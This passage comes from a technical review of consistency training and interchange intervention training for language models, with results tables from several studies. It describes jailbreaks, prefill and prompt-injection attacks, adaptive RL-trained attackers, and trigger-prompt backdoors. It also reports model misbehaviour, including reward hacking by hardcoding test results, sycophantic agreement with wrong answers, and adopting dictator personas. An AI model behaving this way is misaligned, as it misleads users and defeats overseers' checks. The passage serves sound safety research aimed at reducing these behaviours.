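In one test, the user asked what increases the risk of lung cancer and added that a leading expert favored the answer "saturated fat." After BCT, Qwen3-8B correctly identified high-dose beta-carotene supplements as the answer in its reasoning, but then decided that it should follow the expert and chose saturated fat. After on-policy training, it chose the supplements.

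Even after on-policy training, about 10% of gpt-oss-20b's answers still differed between the clean and cued prompts. Han and colleagues did not run a paraphrase baseline, so some of these differences may come from the change in wording alone.

The on-policy method also did less damage to other abilities. On benchmarks of science, mathematics and instruction following, BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original. BCT's losses were much larger than Chua and colleagues had found, possibly because Chua and colleagues mixed ordinary instructions into the training data, whereas Han and colleagues describe training on the cue pairs alone.

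On-policy training takes longer and costs more than BCT because the student must write new responses throughout training. In the sycophancy experiments, three on-policy runs took about 48 hours in total and cost about $50. Six BCT runs took about two and a half hours and cost about $9, including the time to generate the answers.

Neither this comparison nor the one by Irpan and colleagues tested a new kind of cue on this task, so they don't show how far the training transfers. In both comparisons, the suggested answers were always wrong, in training and in testing, so a model could do well even if it resisted users who are right. Gupta and colleagues were concerned about this drawback.

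### When the clean answer is itself bad

All of these methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, training makes the bad behavior more consistent. In one of Han and colleagues' training examples, the user suggests an option that the dataset counts as wrong. The original model chooses that option even without the suggestion, so BCT trains the model to give that answer.

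Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe. In their experiments on harmful requests, they kept only prompts to which the model already responded safely. Someone has to judge the clean responses to apply this filter, so the method loses part of the advantage of not needing labels.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the danger directly. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 deliberately flawed models. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs and measured whether each flaw became more or less common. The flaws were:

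- *Reward hacking*, or exploiting weaknesses in how someone scores the model's work, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test results instead of computing them.
- *Emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, here risky financial advice, leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- A *spurious correlation* in restaurant reviews, where the model predicted a high rating whenever a review mentioned the ambiance.
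- *Sycophancy*, which they produced with about 20 arithmetic examples in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too, on average 77.6% of the time.

The seven methods included BCT and *activation consistency training* (ACT), which matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its outputs. For each method, the table shows the change in how often each flaw appeared, in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

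| Flaw | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell in at least 19 of the 20 runs with each method. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs with ACT. With BCT it fell in 7 of 20, which could easily happen by chance, so the evidence that BCT increases sycophancy is weak. The results for the spurious correlation could also be due to chance.

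Africa and Mani attribute the contrast to how much each behavior varies. Their models' reward hacking took many forms, such as trying to guess the test cases or repeating one question to inflate a count, and pressure to behave consistently could disrupt it. Sycophantic responses nearly all followed one pattern of validation and praise, which the same pressure could reinforce. As evidence, they compared responses from an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the same prompts, and found that the two models' responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because it compares two models rather than one model's responses to a clean and a cued prompt.

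Africa and Mani also explain why their result differs from that of Irpan and colleagues, who started with ordinary models that rarely flattered anyone on clean prompts. They say the deliberately sycophantic models often flattered users even on clean prompts, so their clean responses already contained the flaw. How this happened is unclear, since their sample clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and offers no opinion to agree with. The models may have learned to praise the user whether or not the user gives an opinion.

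The large drop in reward hacking also calls for caution, since some of the models may have stopped exploiting their tests because they could no longer do most tasks. Models averaged 25.7% on MMLU after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, where guessing would give 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged 52% to 53%. The study's version of BCT also differed from the original in that it matched next-token probabilities over the shared ending of the two sequences, instead of fine-tuning on a complete saved response.

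The other five methods create new training answers from the model's own output. One samples three answers to a prompt and keeps the one the model is most confident in. Africa and Mani prove that keeping the highest-scoring answer makes a flaw more or less common depending on whether high-scoring answers are more or less likely to show it. In practice, the scores had little relation to the flaws, and reward hacking fell about as much when the researchers kept a single answer without choosing among several.

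Africa and Mani trained each model, as a control, on its single most probable answer to each prompt, to separate the effect of choosing answers from the effect of further training. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Four of the five methods raised sycophancy by 4.2 to 7.8 points. They conclude that training on a model's own answers suppresses unstable flaws, while selecting or refining the answers increases sycophancy.

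The second half of that conclusion is less certain. Only one of the methods differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison. The scores also had little connection with sycophancy, so it is unclear how choosing answers by score would increase sycophancy. The control also can't explain the increases under BCT and ACT, because those methods don't choose among answers.

For chatbots in public use, the most relevant comparison is between the *base model* of Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only to predict text, and the *instruction-tuned* version, which Meta trained further to act as a helpful assistant. Averaged over the five methods that create new answers, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base model and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned one. The comparison did not include BCT or ACT, but BCT reduced sycophancy in two other instruction-tuned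 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The outcome can also depend on model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the five methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, although they had usually reduced it in smaller models. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models exploit their tests more coherently, which would make the behavior as stable as sycophancy is in small ones. They advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means before using consistency training, and to test again for bad behavior afterward at the model size they intend to release.

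## Matching the model's internal activations

In the patching experiment by Irpan and colleagues, copying activations from a clean prompt into the cued run made Gemma 2 2B much more likely to resist the user's wrong suggestion. A deployed chatbot can't use this fix because a real prompt already contains the cue and has no clean version to copy from. Irpan and colleagues therefore developed *activation consistency training* (ACT), which trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself when it reads the cued prompt.

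### The loss

ACT minimizes the distance between two sets of activations:

loss = average over t and l of ‖h_{t,l}(cued prompt; θ) − h_{t,l}(clean prompt; θ₀)‖²

Here h_{t,l} is the residual stream at token t after layer l, θ is the model's current weights, and θ₀ is its weights before training. The squared distance ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two activation vectors. If a token's activations were (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (5, 0) on the cued one, the squared distance would be 2² + 1² = 5. In Gemma 3 4B, each token has 2,560 numbers at each layer instead of two.

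The target activations come from the original weights and stay fixed during training. If the target changed with the weights, training could lower the loss by changing how the network processes the clean prompt. In the extreme case, every prompt could end up with the same activations. With a fixed target, training can lower the loss only by bringing the activations on the cued prompt closer to the original clean ones.

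ACT compares only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. For example, the clean prompt might be "What is 2 + 2? (A): 4 (B): 5", and the cued prompt might put "A math expert usually answers (B)" in front of it. The question and options are the same in both prompts, but their activations differ because each token's activations depend on the tokens before it. The cue's tokens have no counterparts in the clean prompt. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match activations at every position, training became unstable.

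This restriction leaves the cue's own activations alone, so the model can still use them while it writes its answer. That may help explain why ACT raised Gemma 2 2B's resistance from 49% to only 64%, while copying, which overwrote the whole prompt, reached 86%. ACT also has few tokens to match when the cue is near the end of the prompt, and Gupta and colleagues later found that ACT's effect fades when the cue follows the answer options.

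Irpan and colleagues also tried training only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers. The model then resisted wrong suggestions 60% of the time, so some of the useful changes seem to occur in earlier layers.

### Suggested answers and jailbreaks

When prompts suggested a wrong answer, ACT and BCT worked about equally well in the four Gemma models, with results within 2.4 percentage points of each other. Accuracy on clean questions rose slightly in three of these models after ACT, even though ACT never trains on answers. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT raised the rate at which the model avoided the wrong suggestion only from 86.0% to 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, and accuracy on clean questions fell from 90.3% to 87.8%. BCT did better on both measures.

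The methods differed much more on *jailbreaks*, prompts that wrap a harmful request in misleading text to get a model to comply. Irpan and colleagues trained on pairs of prompts in which the model had refused the plain request but complied with the wrapped one. The table shows how often each model complied with the wrapped requests in ClearHarm, a separate test set.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
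|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |

BCT had an advantage, but it also made models refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. On one set of 105 such requests, Gemini answered 98.1% before training, 95.2% after ACT and 73.1% after BCT. Irpan and colleagues did not include harmless requests in the training data, and they expect that adding some would reduce these refusals.

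ACT's results may be weaker partly because of where jailbreaks put their text. If some of it comes after the request, the two prompts may share little more than the marker that ends them. Applying both losses to Gemini at once did not help. The results were close to those of BCT alone, possibly because the ACT loss had such a small weight that BCT dominated the training.

### Evidence that the solutions differ

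Irpan and colleagues tested whether BCT and ACT produce the same internal change. They trained Gemma 3 4B with each method to resist suggested answers and tracked both losses during each run. Training with BCT increased the distance between activations on the cued and clean prompts, and training with ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. They concluded that the methods learn "mechanistically different solutions".

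The result shows that a model can learn to give its clean answer without its activations becoming more alike, but it is weaker evidence about how each model resists the cue. The ACT loss compares the trained model with the original one, so it can rise when training shifts the activations on all prompts in the same way, even if the cue makes less difference than before. It also counts internal differences that have no effect on the answer. In a later test on two other models, Gupta and colleagues found that most of the errors remaining after either method still passed through the same small group of components.

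### Matching attention patterns

A trainer can also match the model's attention weights. Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each. A cue can change the answer by drawing weight away from the question. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced *attention consistency training* (AttCT), which trains each head to distribute its weight on the cued prompt as the same head in the original model does on the clean prompt.

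AttCT measures the difference between two sets of weights, P and Q, with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(P/M), weighted by P. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and never exceeds log 2, so no single head can dominate the loss. A second new method, MLPCT, matches activations inside each layer's *MLP*, the part that processes each token separately.

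Gautam and colleagues trained five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to resist suggested answers. On held-out questions, AttCT removed about 98% of the suggestion's effect, ACT 96%, MLPCT 81% and BCT only 22%. BCT had done about as well as ACT in Irpan and colleagues' experiments on some of the same models, so its poor result here probably reflects the training settings.

The improvement carried over only partly to a different sycophancy benchmark, which covers political, philosophical and technical opinions. A non-sycophantic model would agree with the user 50% of the time on this benchmark. The average agreement rate was 90% before training, 80% after ACT and 84% after AttCT. ACT therefore removed only about a quarter of the excess agreement, although it had almost eliminated the effect of the kind of cue used in training.

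AttCT had mixed results on jailbreaks. Average compliance on ClearHarm fell from 35% to 27%, but Qwen3-4B's compliance rose from 6% to 27%.

### From one persona to 43 others

Gautam and colleagues also applied consistency training to several new problems. In one, the prompt contains facts about a person's life that are harmless individually but together suggest who the person is. A model may then answer as that person, even if the person is a dictator. With the largest number of facts, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took on the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time. A judge model rated the values in its answers 11 out of 100 on average.

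The training set contained 200 prompts with facts about Hitler, and the test covered 44 real and fictional people, 43 of whom had not appeared in training. The table shows the results with the largest number of facts. The last column covers benign figures such as Marie Curie, for whom a low score means that training damaged previously acceptable answers.

| Method | Adopts a harmful identity | Values score, harmful figures | Values score, benign figures |
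|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 96 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 98 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 60 |

BCT worked equally well when the training facts were about Gandhi, so the model had not simply learned to avoid being Hitler. ACT transferred unevenly. The model trained with ACT never adopted the identities of Saddam Hussein or Muammar Gaddafi, but it always adopted Attila's.

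All four test questions were also among the 19 used in training, so these results may not hold for other questions. BCT's perfect scores for all 44 people could mean that the model learned to ignore biographical facts, or that it learned fixed answers to those four questions.

A related experiment suggests that the position of biographical facts in the prompt matters too. BCT on a different problem, repeated criticism from the user, raised a Gemma model's average values score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after. ACT changed neither score by more than 4 points.

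### Problems without matching tokens

Matching activations on the prompt cannot counter a *prefill attack*, in which someone else supplies the opening words of the model's reply. These words come after the prompt, and a transformer's activations at each token don't depend on later tokens. The attack therefore doesn't change the activations on the prompt, so ACT and AttCT have nothing to correct. BCT can train on the rest of the reply, and it eliminated the extra compliance caused by the attack, which had been 52 percentage points in a Llama model and 36 in a Gemma model.

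Long conversations pose a different problem. Gautam and colleagues had a user reject Gemma 3 27B's answers 20 times in a row, which often led the model to write in a distressed tone. Before training, 62% of its replies to everyday requests were highly distressed at the twentieth turn. BCT reduced this rate to zero, while ACT, AttCT and MLPCT raised it to between 85% and 90%. Ordinary instruction training also raised the rate to 78%, so the matching may account for only part of the increase. On math puzzles, ACT, AttCT and MLPCT left the rate close to its original 89%.

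Gautam and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. First, the clean prompt contains only the original question, so most of the conversation has no clean counterpart to match. Second, only a small part of the activations may encode the distressed tone, so a loss applied to all of them "dilutes" the correction.

In the last new problem, models had learned to misbehave when given a particular system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. On one dataset, restoring that prompt produced misaligned answers in 29% to 40% of cases. BCT reduced this to nearly zero, and the rate was also at most 3% with reworded or indirect versions of the prompt that BCT had not used. Gautam and colleagues did not try the internal methods on this problem.

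Training on one problem could affect another. BCT on jailbreaks reduced the effect of suggested answers on Gemma 3 27B by 58%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that both problems involve pressure from misleading text and that the model learned to resist it in general. That explanation is doubtful because BCT did not reduce jailbreaks themselves, which succeeded 49% of the time before training and 51% after.

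### The internal analysis

To compare how the methods changed the model's internal activations, Gautam and colleagues gave 300 questions with wrong suggestions to Gemma 3 4B and its four trained versions. For each method, they calculated the average change in activations at the prompt's last token. They then compared the directions of these changes using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

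In the middle layers, ACT, AttCT and MLPCT changed the activations in similar directions, with an average similarity of about 0.75 to 0.8. BCT's change was unrelated to theirs in those layers and partly opposed in a later one. Ordinary fine-tuning did not produce the shared direction, so the similarity is not just a general effect of training.

The difference from BCT is harder to interpret because BCT did not reduce this model's sycophancy. A suggestion raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 52.0 percentage points before BCT and by 52.4 afterward. The analysis therefore seems to compare three successful fixes with a failed one, and it cannot show how BCT works when it succeeds.

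Gautam and colleagues also found that all four changes affected the answer through the residual stream. Cancelling the resulting shift at a middle layer removed almost all of the effect. This is nearly inevitable in a transformer, since later layers receive their input from the residual stream. In a more informative experiment, they took questions on which the original model followed the wrong suggestion and a model trained with one of the internal methods did not. Copying the ACT model's activations into the original model at layer 26 alone corrected 78% of these answers, so replacing the activations at one layer reproduces most of ACT's effect on the answer.

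### Reasoning models

BCT takes more compute for models that reason before they answer, because each training response can contain thousands of words of reasoning. ACT needs only the prompts. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied both methods to five reasoning models.

A jailbreak may reword the whole request so that it shares no text with the plain version. Shah and colleagues therefore matched activations at the tokens that the model's chat format adds to every prompt. These tokens, about six in total, mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. A second term in the loss kept activations on ordinary prompts close to their original values.

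The table shows how often *adaptive attacks* succeeded against each trained model. In these attacks, a second model is trained with reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks against the specific model being tested.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% |
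| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% |

Here ACT did at least as well as BCT on every model, the reverse of Irpan and colleagues' result. The studies used different models, jailbreaks and training settings, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. The side effects were also reversed, with MMLU accuracy falling by 2.7 to 7.9 points after ACT and by 0.4 to 2.4 points after BCT.

The choice of test can also change whether BCT or ACT does better. Shah and colleagues trained the models to resist *prompt injection*, in which text that the model is only supposed to process contains instructions. On one fixed set of injections, gpt-oss-20b followed 4.4% after BCT and 29.6% after ACT. Against an adaptive attacker on another benchmark, BCT failed on 57.4% of examples and ACT on 37.0%.

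Shah and colleagues also tested the models on jailbreaks after replacing their reasoning with reasoning, taken from the undefended model, that favored complying with the harmful request. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of the BCT models often complied. BCT had trained refusals together with the reasoning that led to them, while ACT had changed the activations before the reasoning began.

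In two of the models, much of this change was along a single direction in activation space. Shah and colleagues computed the average difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's. Adding a large multiple of this difference to the original Qwen3-8B's activations made it refuse every jailbreak in the test. Subtracting the same amount from the ACT model's activations reduced its refusal rate from about 96% to 1%. The smaller Qwen model behaved similarly, but the results for the other three models were incomplete.

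This suggests that ACT may not have made the Qwen models process a disguised request the same way as the plain one. The plain requests in the jailbreak training pairs were openly harmful, so the original model probably refused most of them. If so, the model could lower the loss by learning to recognize disguised requests and push its activations toward refusal, while still reacting to the disguise.

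### What a small distance leaves open

Irpan and colleagues described ACT as a "more mechanistic constraint" than BCT. They expected it either to be too hard to train or to work much better, but neither happened. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT overall because it simplifies training.

The claim is correct if the activations match perfectly. A model computes the probabilities of its first output token from the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt. If those activations were exactly the same with and without the cue, the probabilities would be too, so a one-letter answer could not depend on the cue. A longer response could still depend on it, because the model can attend to the cue's text when it computes later tokens.

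Training makes the distance between the activations on the clean and cued prompts small but not zero, and a small distance doesn't guarantee the same answer. Suppose a model has only two activations and answers A when the second is positive and B when it is negative. On the clean prompt they are (10, 0.1), so it answers A. Adding a cue for B changes them to (14, −0.3), a squared distance of 4² + 0.4² = 16.16. If training then restores the first activation to 10 but leaves the second at −0.3, the squared distance falls by 99%, to 0.16, but the model still answers B. If training instead restored only the second, the squared distance would still be 16, but the model would answer A.

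A model's activations contain thousands of numbers at many tokens and layers, so the difference that decides the answer can be an even smaller part of the total. BCT's loss would be high for a model that still answered B, but it would not show which activations were responsible. Researchers can use activation patching to test whether a remaining difference affects the answer.

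## Training a network to follow a chosen causal diagram

A trainer can also use such swaps during training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, introduced this method as *interchange intervention training* (IIT). The trainer draws a causal diagram of how the network should reach its output, then assigns each variable in the diagram to a part of the network. A program copies that part's activations from one input to another and penalizes the network if the output differs from what the diagram predicts. ACT, a simpler internal objective, needs no diagram, but it penalizes all differences in activations, including those that don't matter.

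### From a diagram to a loss

The diagram has a rule for computing each variable from the variables that have arrows into it. Suppose a network receives two inputs, each true or false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. In the diagram, V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is V₁ AND V₂. The trainer assigns V₁ to one of the network's internal units and V₂ to another.

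Now take (false, true) as the base input and (true, false) as the source. Copying V₁ from the source makes it true in the diagram. V₂ was already true, so the diagram's output becomes true, even though it is false for each input alone. The network should therefore also output "true" when the first unit's activation comes from the source and the second unit's comes from the base. The IIT loss adds up the errors over pairs of inputs:

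loss = Σ Loss(IntInv(C, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)))

C is the diagram, N is the network, and b and s are the base and source inputs. Π(V) is the part of the network assigned to the variable V. IntInv is again the output on the base input after the swap. Loss is an ordinary measure of error, such as cross-entropy. If the diagram has several variables, the trainer adds a loss for each.

### What a loss of zero guarantees

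The diagram is a *causal abstraction* of the network if swapping a variable in the diagram always has the same effect as swapping the assigned part of the network. For a diagram with one intermediate variable, this means that for every base input b and source input s,

IntInv(C, b, s, V) = κ(IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)))

where κ converts the network's output into an answer, for example by picking the most probable option. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of pairs for which this equation holds.

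Geiger and colleagues prove that a loss of zero guarantees causal abstraction. No term in the loss can be negative, so if the sum is zero, every term is zero. The two answers must then agree for every pair, provided the measure of error is zero only when they agree. The proof requires a sum over all pairs, but a real task has far too many, so researchers train and test on a sample. The loss also rarely reaches zero in practice.

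Even perfect accuracy is only limited evidence that the network follows the diagram. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the measure uses only the diagram's output after a swap and does not directly check the diagram's variables, rules or arrows.

### The AND network, step by step

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes AND perfectly but fails some of the swaps. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

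unit 1 = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input

unit 2 = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

output = unit 1 + unit 2 − 1

and answers "true" if the output is above zero.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (true, true) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| (true, false) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| (false, true) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| (false, false) | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

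There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, which makes 32 swaps. When unit 1 is swapped, the diagram's output is true for the four pairs in which the source's first input and the base's second input are both true. The network's outputs for these pairs are 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05. Only one is above zero, so three swaps fail, and three also fail for unit 2. The other 26 swaps (81.25%) give the right answer.

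The failures occur because each unit also responds slightly to the other unit's input. For (true, true), the two main weights add up to 0.95, which is below the threshold of 1, and the two small weights raise the total to 1.05. A swap can remove one or both of these small contributions.

One training update fixes this. It uses the swap described above, with (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source. The network's output is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, but the diagram's is true, so the update raises the weights that contributed:

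- the first input's weight in unit 1 rises from 0.45 to 0.5012;
- the second input's weight in unit 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.5512;
- the constant rises from −1 to −0.9488;
- the units' weights in the output rise from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256.

The same swap now gives 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488, or about 0.13. All 32 swaps succeed, and the answers to the four ordinary inputs are still correct.

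Testing the original network's answers could not have revealed the problem, because the network was already right on every possible input. The combination of 0.45 in unit 1 and 0.50 in unit 2 occurs only with a swap.

The updated network still mixes the two inputs because the small weights are still 0.05. If the base is (false, true), copying unit 1 from (true, true) gives an output of 0.18, while copying it from (true, false) gives 0.13. Under the diagram, both sources should give the same output, since the first input is true in both. Interchange intervention accuracy misses this difference because both outputs count as "true". It would also miss a cue that changed a chatbot's probabilities but not its most probable answer.

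### Three experiments

Geiger and colleagues compared IIT with two other ways of using the same diagram. In *data augmentation*, they recombined the inputs themselves and used the diagram to label the results. In *multi-task training*, small classifiers predicted the diagram's variables from the assigned parts of the network. This encourages each part to contain the right information but, as with a probe, does not ensure that the network uses it.

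Each image in the first task showed four handwritten digits in a grid. The top left digit determined which of the other three was the answer: 0 to 3 meant the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. Some digits never appeared in certain positions in the training data, such as a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, but did appear there in the test set. The researchers assigned each of the four digits to its own quarter of an early layer in an image network. The table shows percentages on the test set.

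| Training | Correct answers | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Multi-task | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Data augmentation | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| IIT | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.1 | 16.9 |

In the successful version of IIT, a digit's activations could move to a different quarter, so the network got practice with a 2 in the top right. Without such moves, IIT failed almost completely. Data augmentation, which also moved digits between positions, came within about 3 points of the successful version. Most of the improvement over standard training therefore seems to come from assuming that a digit means the same thing in every position, rather than from making the swaps internally.

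In the second task, a network read a command such as "walk to the yellow square" and produced a sequence of moves on a grid. The diagram had variables for the target's size, color and shape and for its horizontal and vertical distance. The researchers tested the network on color and shape combinations, sizes, directions and route lengths that were not in the training data. They did not try data augmentation here. The table shows the percentage of sequences that were entirely correct.

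| Training | New color and shape | New size and shape | New direction | Longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Multi-task | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| IIT | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

IIT helped most with new sizes, and combining it with multi-task training gave the best result in every column. But even the combined method usually failed when the target was in a new direction or required a longer route, so a network can learn the diagram's structure for familiar cases without applying it to every new one.

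The third task was natural language inference with artificial sentences, such as "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The diagram had one intermediate variable, the logical relation between the two verb phrases. After IIT, BERT reached nearly 100% on both ordinary accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy if the researchers assigned this variable to the sixth layer or later. Data augmentation also produced perfect answers, but very low interchange intervention accuracy.

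That low score illustrates the same point as the AND network, this time in a real language model. It doesn't mean that the augmented model lacked the intermediate variable, though. The model may have stored the variable somewhere else, since its training didn't specify a location.

### Leaving out the arrow from the cue

To require that a cue have no effect, a trainer can include the cue in the diagram but draw no arrow from it to the answer. In the planet example, Q could be the content of the question and S the user's suggestion, with an arrow from Q to the answer and none from S. The diagram then predicts that swapping S changes nothing, so the target after a swap is the answer to the base question:

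loss = Σ Loss(C(b), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(S)))

If the base prompt contains "I think it's B" and the source prompt contains "I think it's C", the model should still answer A after the program copies the activations assigned to S. A trainer without answer labels could use the model's answer to the clean prompt as the target, as BCT does.

A model could satisfy this loss without ignoring the suggestion. If the assigned part contained no information about the suggestion, swapping that part's activations would have no effect, and the suggestion could still affect the answer through another part. The trainer can make this harder by also swapping Q. When a second question's activations replace the first's, the model should answer the second question, whatever suggestion remains in the prompt.

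The trainer can also add a second output to the diagram, the model's reply to "What did I suggest?", and draw an arrow to it from S. Swapping S should then change that reply from B to C but leave the answer about planets as A. This would train the model to remember the suggestion without following it. A loss on the distance between activations cannot distinguish remembering the suggestion from following it.

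### Parts of the network with no assigned role

Ordinary IIT never swaps the parts of the network that the diagram leaves out, so they can still affect the output. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with three parts that should compute 3x + 2 using only the first part. The other two parts might add x and −x to the output. These cancel out in every ordinary run and in every swap of the first part, so the network passes both tests. But if x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, swapping the second part alone changes the output from 5 to 9.

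Their remedy, *strict* IIT, adds a loss for swaps of unassigned parts:

strictness loss = Σ Loss(y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U))

U is a part of the network with no role in the diagram, and y_b is the correct output for the base input. The loss is low when the network still outputs y_b after the swap. This is the same requirement as for a cue with no arrow to the answer, but applied to a part of the network instead of a feature of the input.

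The researchers used strict IIT to create InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers whose internal structure is known. For 85 of them, the diagrams came from short programs that a tool called Tracr had converted into transformers. The last one learned a simplified version of the task of working out who receives something in a sentence. Researchers can use these networks to check whether a method for finding the important parts of a network finds the right ones.

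The 16 networks in the main evaluation were trained until they passed every swap in the validation data, for both assigned and unassigned parts. Swapping unassigned parts often changed the output of comparison networks trained with ordinary IIT. The strictness loss largely removed these effects.

Replacing an unassigned part's activations with their average also had no effect, but setting them to zero sometimes had one. Strict IIT allows an unassigned part to contribute a constant amount, which zeroing removes. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues note that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable, but they accept that the networks may not follow their diagrams exactly. The strictness loss also covers only inputs like those in the training data, so an unassigned part could start to matter on unfamiliar ones.

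### Restaurant reviews and blood glucose

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used IIT to explain classifiers that predict the overall rating of a restaurant review. A *causal proxy model* imitates such a classifier but keeps the reviewer's opinions of food, service, noise and ambiance in four separate groups of activations. The training data included reviews that people had edited to change one of these opinions.

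Suppose a review praises the food, and an editor has changed it to criticize the food. The proxy receives the original review, but its food activations come from an unrelated review that also criticizes the food. Training pushes the proxy's output toward the original classifier's output on the edited version. When training used sampled reviews instead of human edits, it also included pairs in which the opinion stayed the same, so the swap should not have changed the output.

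After training, the proxy could estimate how the original classifier would respond to a changed opinion without needing an edited review. For a BERT classifier, its average error was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Without the interchange loss, the error was 0.79. A simpler proxy that received the changed opinion as an extra input token also achieved 0.45, so accurate estimates did not require internal swaps. The swaps did, however, give each opinion a known location in the network.

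Knowing where the network represents an opinion also makes it possible to remove that opinion's influence. Wu and colleagues replaced the food activations with those from reviews that didn't mention food, which reduced the correlation between opinions of the food and predicted ratings by 57.5%. Some of the remaining correlation may be harmless, since people who like the food often like the service too, and the service should still affect the rating. But the swap also changed the correlations for the other opinions.

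*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) used IIT to train a network that predicted blood glucose after breakfast in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The causal diagram came from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration had accepted. Each of the diagram's 13 variables, such as the glucose in the stomach or the insulin in the liver, had its own small module in the network.

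The researchers first simplified the simulator by removing terms that created loops between variables. With this version, IIT gave a lower average error than standard training at 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after the meal. The ranges of results overlapped, and there were too few runs for a significance test. With the full simulator, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at every time.

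The simulator supplied both the diagram and the data, so the study could not show what happens when the diagram is wrong about real patients. Esponera and Cinà warn that IIT would train the network to follow the incorrect diagram. They could also calculate the loss separately for each module, which helped them see where the network followed the simulator least closely. The loss was highest for three modules that represented glucose in the blood and tissues.

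### What researchers have tried with language models

Researchers have applied IIT to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all far smaller than current chatbots. Besides the review classifiers, Esponera and Cinà list work that used IIT to train a smaller copy of BERT and to teach language models about the letters inside their tokens. *CAuSE* (2025) used an IIT loss to produce explanations of multimodal classifiers, which take more than one kind of input.

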